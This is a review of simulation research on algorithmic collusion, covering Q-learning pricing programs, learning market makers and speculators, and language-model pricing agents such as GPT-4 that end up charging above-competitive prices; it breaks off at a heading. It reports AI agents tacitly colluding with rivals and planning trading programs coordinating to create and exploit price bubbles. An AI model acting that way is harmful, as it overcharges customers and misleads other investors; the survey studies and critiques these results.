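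Across 100 runs, profit gains after 50,000 rounds ranged from 0.10 to 0.60, with a mean of about 0.30. This mean is far lower than in the 2020 study, and lower than the 0.40 that Frick gives for sellers who price at random. At 30 price changes an hour, 50,000 rounds take about ten weeks, and at one change an hour they take nearly six years.

To test for punishment, Frick froze the strategies and forced each program to cut its price for one round to the level that would earn it the most in that round. The cut was unprofitable in 36 percent of cases. In those cases, the rival retaliated for one round and prices then climbed back gradually. In one run that Frick examined in detail, prices returned to a high level after small changes but ended up close to the competitive price after large ones. This looks more like calibrated punishment than the response of the 2020 strategies, which hardly depended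 on the size of the cut.

But the share of unprofitable cuts did not grow as prices rose. It was 41 percent after 10,000 rounds, when prices were still nearly competitive, 29 percent after 30,000 rounds, and 36 percent at the end. If learned punishment were driving the price increase, one would expect the share to rise more clearly.

Frick also points out that the profitable cuts typically gained only hundredths of a percent, but this figure spreads the gain from a single round over 100 rounds. At a profit gain of 0.30, both sellers charge about 1.56. The best one-round cut then raises profit in that round by about 1 percent, or 0.01 percent when averaged over 100 rounds, even if the rival doesn't react. Such small gains are therefore compatible with no punishment at all.

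Frick also repeated the cut for five rounds, and 83 percent of the cuts that had been unprofitable remained so. This goes beyond the 2020 test, but Frick did not calculate the best possible plan against each rival, which Lopes de Moraes and De Losso did for Q-learning. Some of Frick's programs learned to deter simple price cuts in about one-seventeenth of the time the 2020 programs took to settle, but most did not learn to deter them.

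Additional sellers weaken collusion among these programs too. In Frick's simulations, the mean profit gain was 0.25 with three sellers, and punishment took about 100,000 rounds to develop with four. Hettich's deep Q-networks reached a gain of 0.30 with three sellers and priced competitively with seven or more. When Hettich gave the networks the average, minimum and maximum of last round's prices instead of the full list, the gain rose to 0.57 with three sellers and was still 0.27 with five.

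## Simulations that change the opponent

Most programs in these simulations are tested only against the rival they trained with. In the original design, the two firms have the same costs, face the same demand, and use the same algorithm with the same learning rate, exploration schedule, price list and starting entries. Their programs also train together from the first round. A real firm can't count on any of this, since its rival may use another algorithm, a language model or a human pricing manager. The 2020 study also tested firms with unequal costs, but their programs still used the same algorithm and trained together.

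### New partners

In rematching, researchers train many pairs separately and then match a program from one pair with a program from another. Firms, algorithms and settings stay the same, so any change in prices comes from the unfamiliar partner.

In 2020, Calvano and colleagues switched exploration off but let the rematched programs keep learning. The profit gain fell from 0.85 to about 0.20 and then rose again. The new pairs settled in less than a tenth of the original training time, at a somewhat lower profit gain than before. Switching exploration back on restored the original level.

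Luo, Schoepflin and Wang (2026), in *Algorithmic Collusion at Test Time*, estimate that the recovery takes roughly 40,000 rounds. That is about eight weeks at 30 price changes an hour, or nearly 14 months at one change every 15 minutes, the pace Luo and colleagues assume for Amazon. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso point out that the firms would lose real profits during this period.

The programs can recover without exploring because their tables still contain high estimates from the first partnership. These estimates work much like optimistic starting entries, which keep prices high even among programs that cannot punish, so the recovered prices could be spurious collusion.

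Eschenbaum, Mellgren and Zahn (2021), in *Robust Algorithmic Collusion*, switched learning off as well. They trained Q-learning programs at eight cost levels, using a list of 20 prices wide enough for every level. For the high-cost firms, most prices on the list were below the competitive price, so pricing at random earned less than competing. Trained pairs still reached profit gains between 0.70 and 0.87 across the cost levels, so a price list tilted toward high prices can't explain all of the high profits in training.

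When Eschenbaum and colleagues matched frozen policies from different training runs, the programs earned competitive profits on average, even when given time to settle. With learning switched on, profits slowly recovered most of the way, as in the 2020 study.

Lopes de Moraes and De Losso repeated the frozen test in the 2020 market with its fifteen prices. The average price index fell from 0.669 between training partners to 0.134 across 2,000 random matchings. In 7.4 percent of matchings, the average price was below the competitive level. The index was only 0.138 even when the programs' original pairs had settled on the same price, evidently because the programs had learned different ways of returning to it.

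Prices again varied widely around the average. In any given round, many of the mismatched programs charged the lowest price on the list, while others charged various higher prices. A forced price cut made no visible difference because prices were already moving so much.

### What the collapse says about punishment

Lopes de Moraes and De Losso conclude that collusion is a convention shared by a pair of programs, not a strategy that either one has on its own. The results support this, but they don't rule out that punishment sustains the collusion, because many different punishment schemes can sustain the same price, and two programs that follow different schemes may fail to cooperate.

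In the two-price market, for example, grim trigger and win-stay-lose-shift each sustain the high price when both sellers use the same strategy. Suppose instead that one seller uses grim trigger, the other uses win-stay-lose-shift, and both charged the low price in the previous round. The win-stay-lose-shift seller raises its price because the last two prices matched, while the grim-trigger seller stays low. The prices now differ, so both charge the low price in the next round, and the cycle repeats. The grim-trigger seller earns an average of 0.295 per round and its rival earns 0.170. They reach this cycle from three of the four possible pairs of starting prices, although both strategies punish price cuts.

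The collapse is therefore stronger evidence about the practical risk than about the mechanism. Two firms that train their programs separately and then freeze them should not expect to collude, even if the programs have learned to punish.

### Overfitting and limited information

Eschenbaum and colleagues attribute the collapse to overfitting, where a program learns peculiarities of its training conditions that don't carry over to new ones. They compared pairs of programs that had settled on the same high price and mapped where each pair would end up from every possible combination of last round's prices. One pair always returned to the high price, while another sometimes ended up elsewhere. When they paired one program from each, the new pair had several possible end points, none of them the original high price.

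In another test, Eschenbaum and colleagues paired each program with a rival whose costs differed from its training partner's. They set product quality so that competitive and monopoly profits stayed the same and only the prices had to change. The profit gain was 72 percent lower on average than in training. Surprisingly, the drop was largest when the new rival's costs differed only slightly. With larger differences, the low-cost seller often did very well while its rival earned little, so the remaining profit was weak evidence of successful coordination.

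Eschenbaum and colleagues then tried to make collusion transferable by letting each program see only its own last price. This cuts the number of situations from 400 to 20, leaving much less room for peculiarities. Training now produced high profits only at some cost levels, mainly higher ones, but those profits stayed practically unchanged when the programs met new partners. They infer that firms could make collusion robust by coordinating the general design of their algorithms, and that competition authorities should watch for such coordination.

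The successful transfer has a simpler explanation. A frozen program whose only input is its own last price follows the same path of prices whatever its rival does. If it returns to a high price from every starting point, it will do so against any rival, including one that undercuts it in every round. The restriction therefore lets high prices carry over to new opponents by removing the program's ability to punish, so the collusion that transfers is spurious. When Eschenbaum and colleagues let the programs continue learning, the programs earned less than they did with frozen policies.

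### Unlike algorithms

Rematched programs still share a learning method. Den Boer and colleagues examined what happens when one firm chooses a different method, Exp3. Exp3 keeps a running total of each price's estimated discounted profit and charges prices with higher totals more often. It corrects for having less information about the prices it rarely charges, and it keeps no record of the rival's prices. There is a known limit to how far Exp3's expected discounted profit can fall below what the best fixed price would have earned, whatever the rival does.

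The table shows the profit gain calculated from total discounted profit, so it includes what the programs earn while they are learning.

| Discount factor | Both use Q-learning | Exp3 against Q-learning | Q-learning against Exp3 | Both use Exp3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.49 |
| 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.52 | 0.46 | 0.47 |
| 0.999 | 0.50 | 0.56 | 0.38 | 0.44 |
| 0.9999 | 0.49 | 0.62 | 0.26 | 0.37 |

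At the highest discount factor, the choice of algorithm is a prisoner's dilemma. A firm earns more with Exp3 whichever algorithm its rival uses, but when both use Exp3, each earns less than if both had used Q-learning. Den Boer and colleagues therefore see no reason to expect rational firms to adopt Q-learning independently. The positive values come from the upward-tilted price list. When the list was centred on the competitive price, all the values were negative, but Exp3 still did better than Q-learning.

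This is a fair objection to using an untrained Q-learning program in a real market, but it doesn't show that Exp3 would beat a trained one. At a discount factor of 0.9999, den Boer and colleagues counted profits over about 84,500 rounds. With exploration fading at the 2020 study's usual speed, the Q-learning program picked about 85 percent of its prices at random over that period, and was still picking 71 percent at random by the end. Exp3 was therefore mostly exploiting random prices rather than a learned strategy.

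Den Boer and colleagues also suggest that a rival could exploit a program that has learned win-stay-lose-shift by alternating between the same strategy and always charging the low price, undercutting just rarely enough that the program keeps its strategy. In the two-price market, this would hurt the program but wouldn't benefit the rival. A seller that always undercuts win-stay-lose-shift earns 0.3679 and 0.2229 in alternate rounds, or 0.295 on average, compared with 0.3375 from keeping the price high. To profit, the rival needs a gap in the program's punishments. In the fifteen-price market, the best plan against a frozen program gains 17.5 percent, which indicates that most programs trained there have such gaps.

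Trained programs differ in how easily a rival can exploit them, within and between learning methods. Luo and colleagues calculated the most profitable reply to each trained program and measured how well the program did against that reply. Some Q-learning programs still earned high profits because cooperating was the rival's best reply. Programs trained with Upper Confidence Bound, adapted to take last round's prices into account, colluded more with one another but were generally easier to exploit. Even a Q-learning program that started with a random table was a best reply to most of them. High profits between two copies of an algorithm therefore don't reliably predict how well it will do against a different one.

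### Would firms choose programs that collude?

Three studies treat the choice of algorithm as a game between firms and look for its equilibria. They reach different conclusions, largely because they count profits from different periods.

*Algorithmic collusion with endogenous exploration* gives each firm a memoryless Q-learning program and lets it choose a fixed exploration rate. Only the long-run average profit counts. The paper proves that both firms earn more than competitive profits in every equilibrium, by comparing two cases:

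1. If one program never explores and the other does, both eventually come to prefer the competitive price. The exploring program still charges higher prices at random, which benefits its rival and reduces its own profit. A firm facing a rival that explores can therefore always beat competitive profits by not exploring.
2. If neither program explores, some starting entries lock both into high prices, so their expected profits are above the competitive level.

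A firm earning no more than competitive profits could do better by switching to zero exploration. Collusion here means any profit above the competitive level, however small, which is a weak definition. The programs have no memory and cannot punish. The proof also assumes that no available price is below the competitive one, so a rival's random prices can only help the firm.

The paper's simulations cover 1,600 pairs of exploration rates in a market with fifteen prices, each run 50 times for two million rounds. Besides the equilibrium without exploration, there is one in which both firms explore more than would maximise their joint profit. Further simulations in a prisoner's dilemma suggest why. The program that explores more learns sooner that undercutting is profitable, and gains from it until its rival catches up. But if it explores too much, the cooperative phases disappear. Competition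 over exploration rates therefore reduces collusion without eliminating it. With more players, equilibrium profits move closer to the competitive level.

In *Algorithmic Collusion is Algorithm Orchestration*, Carissimo, Falniowski and colleagues (2025) let firms choose the learning rate and discount factor as well. Two firms sell identical products with no production costs, at whole-number prices from 0 to 6. The cheaper firm serves the whole market, and each firm's program sees only its rival's last price. With ten values for each of the three settings, a firm has 1,000 options, and Carissimo and colleagues simulated each of the one million possible pairings 40 times. A firm's payoff is its average profit over all 40,000 rounds, including the early ones.

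In the game's only equilibrium, both firms choose a learning rate of 0.12, an exploration rate of 0.278 and a discount factor of 0.22. Prices fluctuate considerably and are only slightly above the competitive level. Some of that excess must come from exploration alone, since more than a quarter of prices are picked at random from a list whose average is 3, the monopoly price. Such a low discount factor also makes punishment a weak deterrent. In this market, a threat to charge 1 forever can sustain a price of 2 only if the discount factor is at least 0.4.

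Carissimo and colleagues conclude that steady high prices require "orchestration", meaning that the designers choose their settings jointly. They also argue that firms have no reason to let exploration fade, as it did in the 2020 programs. But the firms in their game could choose only fixed exploration rates, so the game doesn't test that argument.

The conclusion also depends on counting profits from the start of training. When Carissimo and colleagues counted only what the final strategies would earn, the equilibrium discount factor rose to 0.99 and the exploration rate to 0.44. Firms that train their programs before using them may therefore prefer patient programs that explore a lot, even without coordinating. But Carissimo and colleagues argue that ignoring profits during training makes sense only if the programs train together and nobody minds the losses, which would itself require coordination.

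Luo and colleagues avoid part of this dispute by separating training from use. They ran 500 training sessions, which produced 1,000 Q-learning programs, and grouped the programs by how much they colluded and how well they withstood exploitation. Each firm chooses a group and the rate at which its program will keep learning in the market, then receives a random program from that group. The two firms' programs play each other for 10,000 rounds, or about three months if prices change every 15 minutes. Competing programs never come from the same training session.

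Collusion persists in this game when both firms have a unit cost of 1. In one equilibrium, both firms choose programs that colluded in training but are easy to exploit, and set a high learning rate of 0.5. Their profit gain is about 0.70. In another, firms choose at random between these programs and more robust ones, and the gain is about 0.50. Collusion does not persist when costs are unequal, and it is weaker when both firms' costs are lower or when the programs have only 3,000 rounds to adapt.

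Luo and colleagues' result is the best evidence that separately trained programs can reach high prices within a realistic time. It is much weaker evidence that the programs carry a collusive strategy into the market. Before play began, the researchers rescaled each program's table so that its highest entry equalled the value of lasting collusion. Programs with random tables and the same scaling reached a profit gain of about 0.65 against each other, nearly as much as the trained programs. So optimistic entries and fast learning seem to account for most of the high profits, while training mainly protects a program from exploitation. The researchers also found no evidence of credible threats among the trained pairs, meaning threats that would be worthwhile for a seller to carry out.

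When firms could also choose less optimistic entries, they chose them in equilibrium, along with robust programs, and collusion declined. A firm that expects its rival to cooperate does well with optimistic entries, but they leave it vulnerable if the rival doesn't cooperate.

### Does collusion require an agreement?

In the 2026 version of their paper, den Boer and colleagues argue that firms would seem to need an explicit cartel agreement to synchronise as closely as they do in the standard simulations. Both firms must commit to the same Q-learning algorithm, start at the same moment and use the same settings and price lists. If they are right, the simulations depict a conventional cartel that uses software, and competition law already covers such cartels.

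The argument is weakest for the learning settings. In their 2022 version, den Boer and colleagues themselves expected the results to hold if each firm chose its own learning rate and exploration speed within reasonable bounds. Luo and colleagues found that collusion in their game did not depend on the firms choosing exactly the same learning rate. Identical settings aren't evidence of an agreement either, since all three games have equilibria in which both firms independently make the same choice.

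Whether the programs start out learning together matters more. Programs that have stopped learning lose nearly all their coordination when they are paired with a new partner. Programs that continue to learn can regain high prices, so joint training isn't necessary, although without it firms may have to wait months for those prices. The rematching studies also don't establish that punishment sustains the prices that return.

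The synchronisation argument is strongest for the starting entries and the choice of algorithm. Den Boer and colleagues point out that the standard starting entries require a firm to know its profit at every combination of prices, although the programs supposedly begin knowing nothing about the market. Luo and colleagues' firms collude less when they can choose their starting entries. Luo and colleagues also trained all their programs in markets with the same price list and cost levels as the market where they later competed. Firms that had to estimate demand separately would probably differ more.

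Den Boer and colleagues argue that a truly dangerous algorithm would have to do well against competitive rivals as well as collude with willing ones. They expect it to need three parts: one that learns to collude, one that competes, and one that decides which to use against the current rival. They cite two algorithms that show this can be done. But a programmer who builds such an algorithm intends it to collude when it can, so its collusion wouldn't be spontaneous.

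Firms may also end up with matching programs without dealing with each other. Eschenbaum and colleagues mention competitors that buy pricing services from the same supplier, and Carissimo and colleagues mention online platforms that give their sellers pricing algorithms. A supplier or platform could give every seller the same algorithm, settings and starting entries, and could even train the programs together. The synchronisation would then be deliberate, but it would not require the sellers to agree on anything.

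## Simulated financial markets: market makers and traders

Training time is less of an obstacle in financial markets than in retail. A program that receives one request per second gets 23,400 in a trading day of six and a half hours and reaches a million in about 43 trading days. At ten requests per second, it reaches a million in less than a week. Learning is harder in other ways, though, because chance affects every profit and some customers know more than the firm they trade with.

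### How market makers earn money

A market maker continuously quotes a price at which it will buy an asset and a slightly higher price at which it will sell. It earns the difference, called the spread, whenever one customer sells to it and another buys from it. It can lose money if its holdings fall in value before it sells them, or if its customers are better informed. A customer who knows good news will buy at any price below the asset's true value, so the market maker sells most often when it should have kept the asset, a problem economists call adverse selection. *Axiomatic Market Making* (2026) describes the usual consequence, a spread that widens as the share of informed customers grows.

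The competitive spread is therefore above zero. It is the spread at which a market maker just breaks even. Colliard, Foucault and Lovo (2025), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Liquidity in Securities Markets*, use a market in which this is easy to calculate. An asset turns out to be worth either 0 or 4, with equal probability. One client at a time considers buying a unit. The most that the client will pay is the asset's true worth plus a random personal amount with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 5. At a price of 2.68, the client buys with a probability of 0.604 if the asset is worth 4 and 0.296 if it is worth 0. The average worth of the units sold is then

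(0.604 × 4 + 0.296 × 0)/(0.604 + 0.296) ≈ 2.68,

so the market maker breaks even. The asset is worth 2 on average, and the extra 0.68 covers the cost of adverse selection. This is half of a full spread, because the model includes only clients who buy. In theory two market makers are enough to bring the price down to 2.68, since at any noticeably higher price each would gain by undercutting the other.

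### Market makers without memory

Colliard and colleagues let two Q-learning programs compete in this market for a million clients, and repeated the simulation 1,000 times. Each program chose among 139 prices, from 1.1 to 14.9. It kept no record of its rival's quotes, so it could not punish a price cut.

In every run, the two programs ended up charging the same price as each other, and it was above the competitive level. The average was 4.97, which is 2.97 above the asset's average worth and more than four times the competitive markup. The monopoly price in this market is about 6.5. Two market makers that charge 5 have a price index of about 0.6 and a profit gain of about 0.87, similar to the average profit gain in the 2020 retail study. A high profit gain is poor evidence of punishment. The size of the markup isn't a forecast for real markets, because the clients' personal amounts vary more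 than the asset's value does in the simulation.

Colliard and colleagues attribute the high prices to noisy feedback. When both programs charge 5, each earns 0.30 per client on average, and a program that undercuts to 4.90 earns 0.59. But the program doesn't observe this average. In about 70 percent of cases the client doesn't buy and the program earns nothing. In 21 percent it earns 0.90, and in 8 percent it earns 4.90. A few unlucky trials can therefore make undercutting look unprofitable. The gain from undercutting is easier to detect at high prices, so prices fell during roughly the first 20,000 clients. They then stopped falling because the gain had become small compared with the noise, and the programs were exploring less.

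Insufficient exploration is a convincing explanation for much of the markup in this market, and several further simulations support it. With one program's price fixed at 5, the other usually learned to charge 4.90, although the average price took 46,000 clients to get there. Learning is therefore harder still when the rival keeps changing its price. When exploration faded sixteen times more slowly, the average final price dropped from 5.03 to 4.11. Prices also became much more competitive when the programs never stopped exploring and gave equal weight to all past profits.

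The starting entries may also contribute. Colliard and colleagues set them between 3 and 6 to make sure the programs tried every price, although no price earns more than about 0.70 per client on average. Similarly optimistic entries kept prices high among the memoryless programs that Calvano and colleagues studied in 2023.

Colliard and colleagues compared the standard market, which has informed clients, with one in which clients were just as likely to buy but their decisions were unrelated to the asset's value. The programs quoted higher prices to informed clients, as theory predicts, but surprisingly earned less on each trade with them. Informed clients buy more often when the sale is bad for the market maker, which makes large profits rarer and the feedback less noisy.

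This comparison leaves out a benefit of informed trading. A new asset is drawn for each client, so one client's information doesn't carry over to the next price. In the richer simulated market of *Market Informedness and Market-Maker Profitability* (2026), informed orders hurt market makers most when the market was poorly informed overall. As more information reached the market, prices became more accurate and market makers' profits tended to rise.

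### Different settings, more rivals and sudden changes

Prices are high even when the programs have different settings. The table shows the average final price when Colliard and colleagues varied each program's learning rate but not how quickly exploration fades.

| | Rival's rate 0.001 | Rival's rate 0.01 | Rival's rate 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Learning rate 0.001** | 5.73 | 4.81 | 4.01 |
| **Learning rate 0.01** | 4.81 | 5.03 | 4.40 |
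| **Learning rate 0.1** | 4.01 | 4.40 | 4.15 |

When they varied the exploration speed as well, the lowest average was 3.86, still far above 2.68. In all of these runs, both programs used Q-learning and trained together, so the comparison addresses only part of the objection about identical programs.

Colliard and colleagues also checked whether a market maker would gain by choosing other settings while its rival kept the standard ones. No alternative raised its profit by a statistically significant amount. A program that learns to undercut sooner takes its rival's customers for a while, but the rival eventually lowers its price too. The lack of a significant gain is only weak evidence that the standard settings are an equilibrium, because profits were so noisy that even 1,000 runs were too few to show whether one of the alternatives was better.

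Prices and markups fell gradually as the number of market makers rose from three to ten. Colliard and colleagues explain that a market maker gains more by undercutting when it would otherwise share the trade with many others, so the programs detect the gain sooner. These runs compare markets of different sizes and don't show what happens when a newcomer enters a market of trained programs.

Trained programs also responded unevenly to changing conditions. When the gap between the asset's two possible values widened from 4 to 7, adverse selection became more costly, and the programs raised their markup from about 3 to almost 4 within a few hundred clients. When the gap narrowed to 1, they didn't change their prices. A program abandons its usual price only if that price starts to earn less than the program's estimate for another price. Lower costs make the usual price more profitable, so the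 program keeps it and clients don't benefit.

In another version, two clients arrived before the asset's value became known. If the first client buys, the asset is more likely to be valuable, so the competitive price rises from 2.8 to 3.4. The programs raised their average price from 4.80 to 5.80 after a first sale. They had less practice at pricing then, because fewer than half of first clients bought and the programs divided those cases into three situations.

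This result weakens the argument that fast markets solve the problem of training time. A program that makes a million trades gets far fewer than a million chances to learn about any unusual situation. The simulated programs also learn the asset's value immediately after serving each client or pair of clients, whereas a real market maker may have to wait much longer to learn whether a sale was a good one.

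### Dealers with inventories

*Dynamics of market making algorithms in dealer markets* (Cont and Xiong, 2023) adds the risk of holding the asset. Its dealers both buy and sell, are penalized for large holdings, and must keep their holdings within a limit. Clients ask all dealers for quotes, and a dealer with better quotes is more likely, but not certain, to win the trade.

The competitive benchmark is now a pair of quotes for each inventory level. In Cont and Xiong's calculations, competitive quotes were lower with five dealers than with two, but not clearly lower with ten than with five. With five or ten dealers, a dealer at its inventory limit would accept a loss on a trade to reduce its holdings. So a wide or narrow quote is hard to interpret without knowing the dealer's inventory.

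In Cont and Xiong's study, dealers that learn with neural networks ended up with spreads above the competitive level, which Cont and Xiong call tacit collusion. However, each dealer sets its quotes based only on its own inventory and never sees its rivals' quotes. If a rival undercuts a dealer and takes its customers, the dealer cannot tell this from its inventory. The study therefore provides evidence of high spreads but not of punishment for undercutting.

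The spreads may partly reflect how training began. Cont and Xiong first trained each network on the quotes and expected profits of a dealer without competitors, because they reasoned that a real dealer would have a rough idea of client demand. So every dealer started with a monopolist's quotes and profit expectations, which could not all be met once they competed. Starting some runs from competitive quotes would show how much the starting point matters.

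The dealers also learned from a replay buffer, as deep Q-networks do. This is unlikely to explain the high spreads because, according to Cont and Xiong, Han (2021) found that replaying old rounds brings prices closer to the competitive level.

### Tick size

Exchanges set a minimum step between prices, called the tick size. A large tick can keep prices high even without learning errors or threats. Suppose the two market makers in Colliard and colleagues' market can charge only whole numbers. If both charge 4, each earns 0.21 per client. A market maker that undercuts must charge 3 and earns only 0.12, even though it makes every sale. Both charging 4 is therefore an equilibrium even in a single round.

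Cartea, Chang and Penalva (2022), in *Algorithmic Collusion in Electronic Markets*, find that a large tick obstructs competition, while a smaller one lowers trading costs but makes the programs take longer to settle. They also prove that in symmetric two-player games, many learning algorithms converge to single-round equilibria, which don't involve threats. They describe their market makers as tacitly colluding, but this theorem doesn't support the explanation that market makers remember and punish a rival's quotes.

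The effect was more complicated in Colliard and colleagues' market, where reducing the tick from 1 to 0.1 raised prices and reducing it further lowered them slightly. A smaller tick makes undercutting more profitable, but it also creates more prices to choose from, so the programs try each one fewer times. When the researchers extended exploration to keep the number of trials per price constant, smaller ticks consistently lowered prices. A regulator that reduces the tick size could therefore see spreads widen if firms don't adjust their programs.

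### Speculators who hold back

*AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (Dou, Goldstein and Ji, 2025) simulates programs that trade as speculators. They receive information about an asset's value and decide how much to trade. Buying on good news pushes the price up, which makes buying less profitable for every speculator.

In an invented example, an asset is worth 12 more than its current price, and each unit the speculators order raises the price by 1. The speculators all pay the new price.

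| | Speculator 1 orders | Speculator 2 orders | Price rises by | Speculator 1 earns | Speculator 2 earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competition | 4 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 16 |
| Cartel | 3 | 3 | 6 | 18 | 18 |
| Speculator 1 breaks ranks | 4.5 | 3 | 7.5 | 20.25 | 13.5 |

Collusion here means trading less. It also harms other investors, because the price then reflects only half of the good news instead of two-thirds.

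The simulated market contains a market maker, investors who pay little attention to information, and noise traders, whose orders are unrelated to the asset's value. *AI Trading in Financial Markets* (Goldstein, 2026) reports that the trading programs earned collusive profits when noise was low or high, but not in between. In both cases, the market became less liquid and prices less informative.

With little noise, the programs learned a price-trigger strategy. They held back while the price stayed within a certain range and traded aggressively after it left that range. In the example, a speculator who deviates raises the price by 7.5 instead of 6. If random orders seldom move the price by as much as 1, the others can detect the deviation from the price alone. More noise would hide it or cause false alarms. According to Dou and colleagues, the strategy also requires a market dominated by investors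 who are insensitive to information. In an earlier version of the paper, they describe the conditions as limited price efficiency and limited information asymmetry.

When there was a lot of noise, the programs traded cautiously because of a learning bias. Random price movements affect the profit on large orders more than on small ones. If noise moves the price by 4, an order of 4.5 units gains or loses 18, while an order of 3 gains or loses 12. A program that happens to lose heavily on an aggressive trade lowers its estimate of that trade's value and may never try it again, so the estimate stays too low. If the program overestimates a trade, it keeps making that trade and the estimate gets corrected. Dou and colleagues call this bias over-pruning. It produces spurious collusion and is closely related to the explanation that Colliard and colleagues give for their market makers.

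The price-trigger strategy is the best evidence of genuine collusion in these financial simulations, because the programs can observe a sign of deviation and respond to it. But a response that makes a simple deviation unprofitable may not deter a longer plan. A stricter test would be to calculate the best plan against a rival whose strategy is held fixed, as Lopes de Moraes and De Losso do.

Brown (2025), in *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, objects to the word "collusion" because it implies a secret agreement, and the Wharton paper itself denies any agreement, communication or intent. Tacit collusion in the economic sense doesn't need an agreement, so the objection is weak against the price-trigger result. It is more convincing for over-pruning, where no threat stops a speculator from trading more.

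Goldstein argues that simulations with programs carry over to real markets better than laboratory experiments with people, because being in a laboratory doesn't change how a program behaves. But a simulation can mislead if its market differs from the real one. Whether these programs punish deviations, make the same mistakes or compete depends on market conditions such as the amount of noise and the share of investors who are insensitive to information.

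### Programs that plan ahead

Ordinary Q-learning reacts to past results without explicitly predicting how an action will change the market. *Financial Market Fragility in the Era of AI Planning* (Dou 2026, joint work with Goldstein and Ji) studies speculators that have a separate planning module. The market also includes investors who buy because prices have risen and arbitrageurs with limited ability to bet against mispricing.

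The planning programs learned to create and exploit bubbles. After good news, they bought aggressively together and pushed the price above the asset's true value. Other investors followed the rising price, and the programs then sold at a profit. Programs without the planning module did not behave this way, according to Goldstein.

Coordinating a bubble is harder than coordinating to trade less. Once the bubble is large, each speculator has an incentive to abandon the plan, and if no large bubble forms, the others have little way to punish one that didn't take part. Dou reports that the programs still learned to coordinate, through a more complex price-trigger rule, when enough investors followed price trends. This is evidence that more sophisticated programs will not necessarily compete. However, the result depends on the limits on arbitrageurs, because traders with enough money could profit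 by selling during the bubble and stop it from growing.

### Unequal information and large orders

Real market makers also differ in what they know. In *Spreads Don't Price a Rival Market Maker's Information* (2026), one learning market maker can predict the next price movement better than its competitors. It avoids more of the bad trades and wins more of the harmless ones, which leaves its competitors with a worse mix of customers. They would need wider spreads to break even, but they must also compete with the better-informed firm. The study finds that the information advantage affects who profits and who loses, but competitors' spreads don't reflect it. Equal profits in simulations with identical market makers may therefore be a poor guide to real markets.

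Other recent studies look at traders who must complete a large order within a limited time. Selling quickly pushes the price down, while selling slowly leaves the trader exposed to price changes. Two traders selling the same asset also lower the price for each other, so both can gain from restraint. *Memory-Induced Supra-Competitive Outcomes Between Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents in Optimal Trade Execution* (2026) links high profits among such traders to memory. Traders with memory can punish each other, but they don't necessarily do so. *Beyond Supra-Competitive Outcomes* (2026) therefore uses forced deviations to test whether the traders' learned responses support their coordination. It cites a similar test in simulated electricity markets, where Seredyński and Tsaousoglou found temporary punishment followed by recovery, but only in some market configurations.

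## Language models that set prices: markets of identical models

Q-learning programs start with no information about their market and need hundreds of thousands of rounds to learn about it. A large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, can set prices from the first round because its developer has already trained it on a huge body of text. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) tested whether such models also end up charging high prices, and several later experiments build on their design.

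### How a language-model pricing agent works

In each round, the firm's software sends the model a text, called the prompt. In Fish and colleagues' design it has five parts:

1. the goal, which is to maximise long-run profit;
2. the cost of making a unit and a price above which nobody will buy;
3. market data for the last 100 rounds, consisting of the agent's own prices, sales and profits and its rival's prices;
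4. notes that the model wrote in the previous round, in one file for plans and another for insights;
5. a form with spaces for observations, new plans, new insights and a price.

The model fills in the form. The software reads the price, calculates sales and profits, and puts the new data and notes into the next prompt. The notes matter because the model has no memory between rounds. When GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, was the only seller, it found the monopoly price in all 12 runs with its notes, but in only six of 12 when the researchers erased both note files after every round.

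Playing the pricing game never changes the model's weights, the numbers fixed during training. The agent behaves differently in round 200 than in round 2 only because its prompt contains different text, so this is not reinforcement learning in the sense used in earlier sections. Developers use reinforcement learning to build language models, but they reward good answers rather than profits in this market.

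The model also starts with knowledge about markets. Keppo, Li and colleagues point out in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) that the model's training text includes textbook accounts of competition among a few sellers. An agent that avoids a price war may therefore be applying what it learned from a textbook, whereas a Q-learning program can only have learned to do so from play.

### The GPT-4 experiment

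Fish and colleagues used the two-seller market of the 2020 study, with a competitive price of 1.473 and a monopoly price of 1.925. Their agents could charge any price instead of choosing from fifteen options. The prompt didn't include the demand function or mention that the rival was a program. Each run lasted 300 rounds. The researchers chose GPT-4 because it was the only one of five models that reliably found the monopoly price when it had no rival.

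The experiment compared two versions of the instructions. Both made long-run profit the top priority and asked the agent to explore different pricing strategies. The first version (the profit wording) added an instruction not to do anything that undermines profitability. The second (the undercutting wording) encouraged risky or aggressive experiments and included a statement that charging less than the competitor usually means selling more. Each version had 21 runs, and the results below are averages over the last 50 rounds.

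Prices were above the competitive level with both wordings. With the undercutting wording, the average price was 1.689 (a price index of 0.48) and the profit gain was 0.55. The profit wording led to considerably higher prices, which exceeded the monopoly price in some runs, and total profits came close to the monopoly level.

The undercutting wording contains a fact about demand that the profit wording leaves out, but agents given the profit wording knew it too. When Fish and colleagues asked fresh agents whether a lower price than the competitor's typically sells more, agents with either wording answered yes 20 times out of 20. The difference therefore came from what the wording led the agents to emphasise.

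Prices also stayed above the competitive level when demand varied at random and when one product was better than the other. In another test, the two sellers had differently worded instructions. Both still charged more than the competitive price, but the seller with the undercutting wording charged less than its rival and earned more. A firm that doesn't know its rival's instructions therefore takes a risk if it chooses the wording that produces the highest prices when both sellers use it.

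In February 2026, Fish and colleagues repeated the experiment with a newer OpenAI model, GPT-5.2, and the profit wording. The average price was 1.79, a price index of 0.70, but the profit gain was only 0.43. Two sellers that both charged 1.79 would have a profit gain of about 0.89, so in some runs the sellers must have charged very different prices or prices well above the monopoly level. The medians are consistent with this, since the median price (1.72) was lower than the average and the median profit was higher. Customers pay too much in such runs even though the sellers have not coordinated well.

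The researchers also tested the agents in an auction where Banchio and Skrzypacz had earlier found collusion among Q-learning programs. Two agents bid repeatedly for an item that is worth the same amount, v, to both, and the higher bidder wins and pays its own bid. Competition should drive bids up to v and profits down to zero. The prompt included a reminder either that lower bids mean lower payments or that higher bids win more often. In 12 runs with each wording, the agents earned 0.115v per round with the first and 0.006v with the second. Two bidders who offered almost nothing and won half the time would each earn 0.5v, so even the first wording produced less than a quarter of the possible gain. The wording therefore determined whether the agents colluded appreciably in the auction, whereas it had changed only the size of the markup in the pricing market.

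### Which objections the design answers

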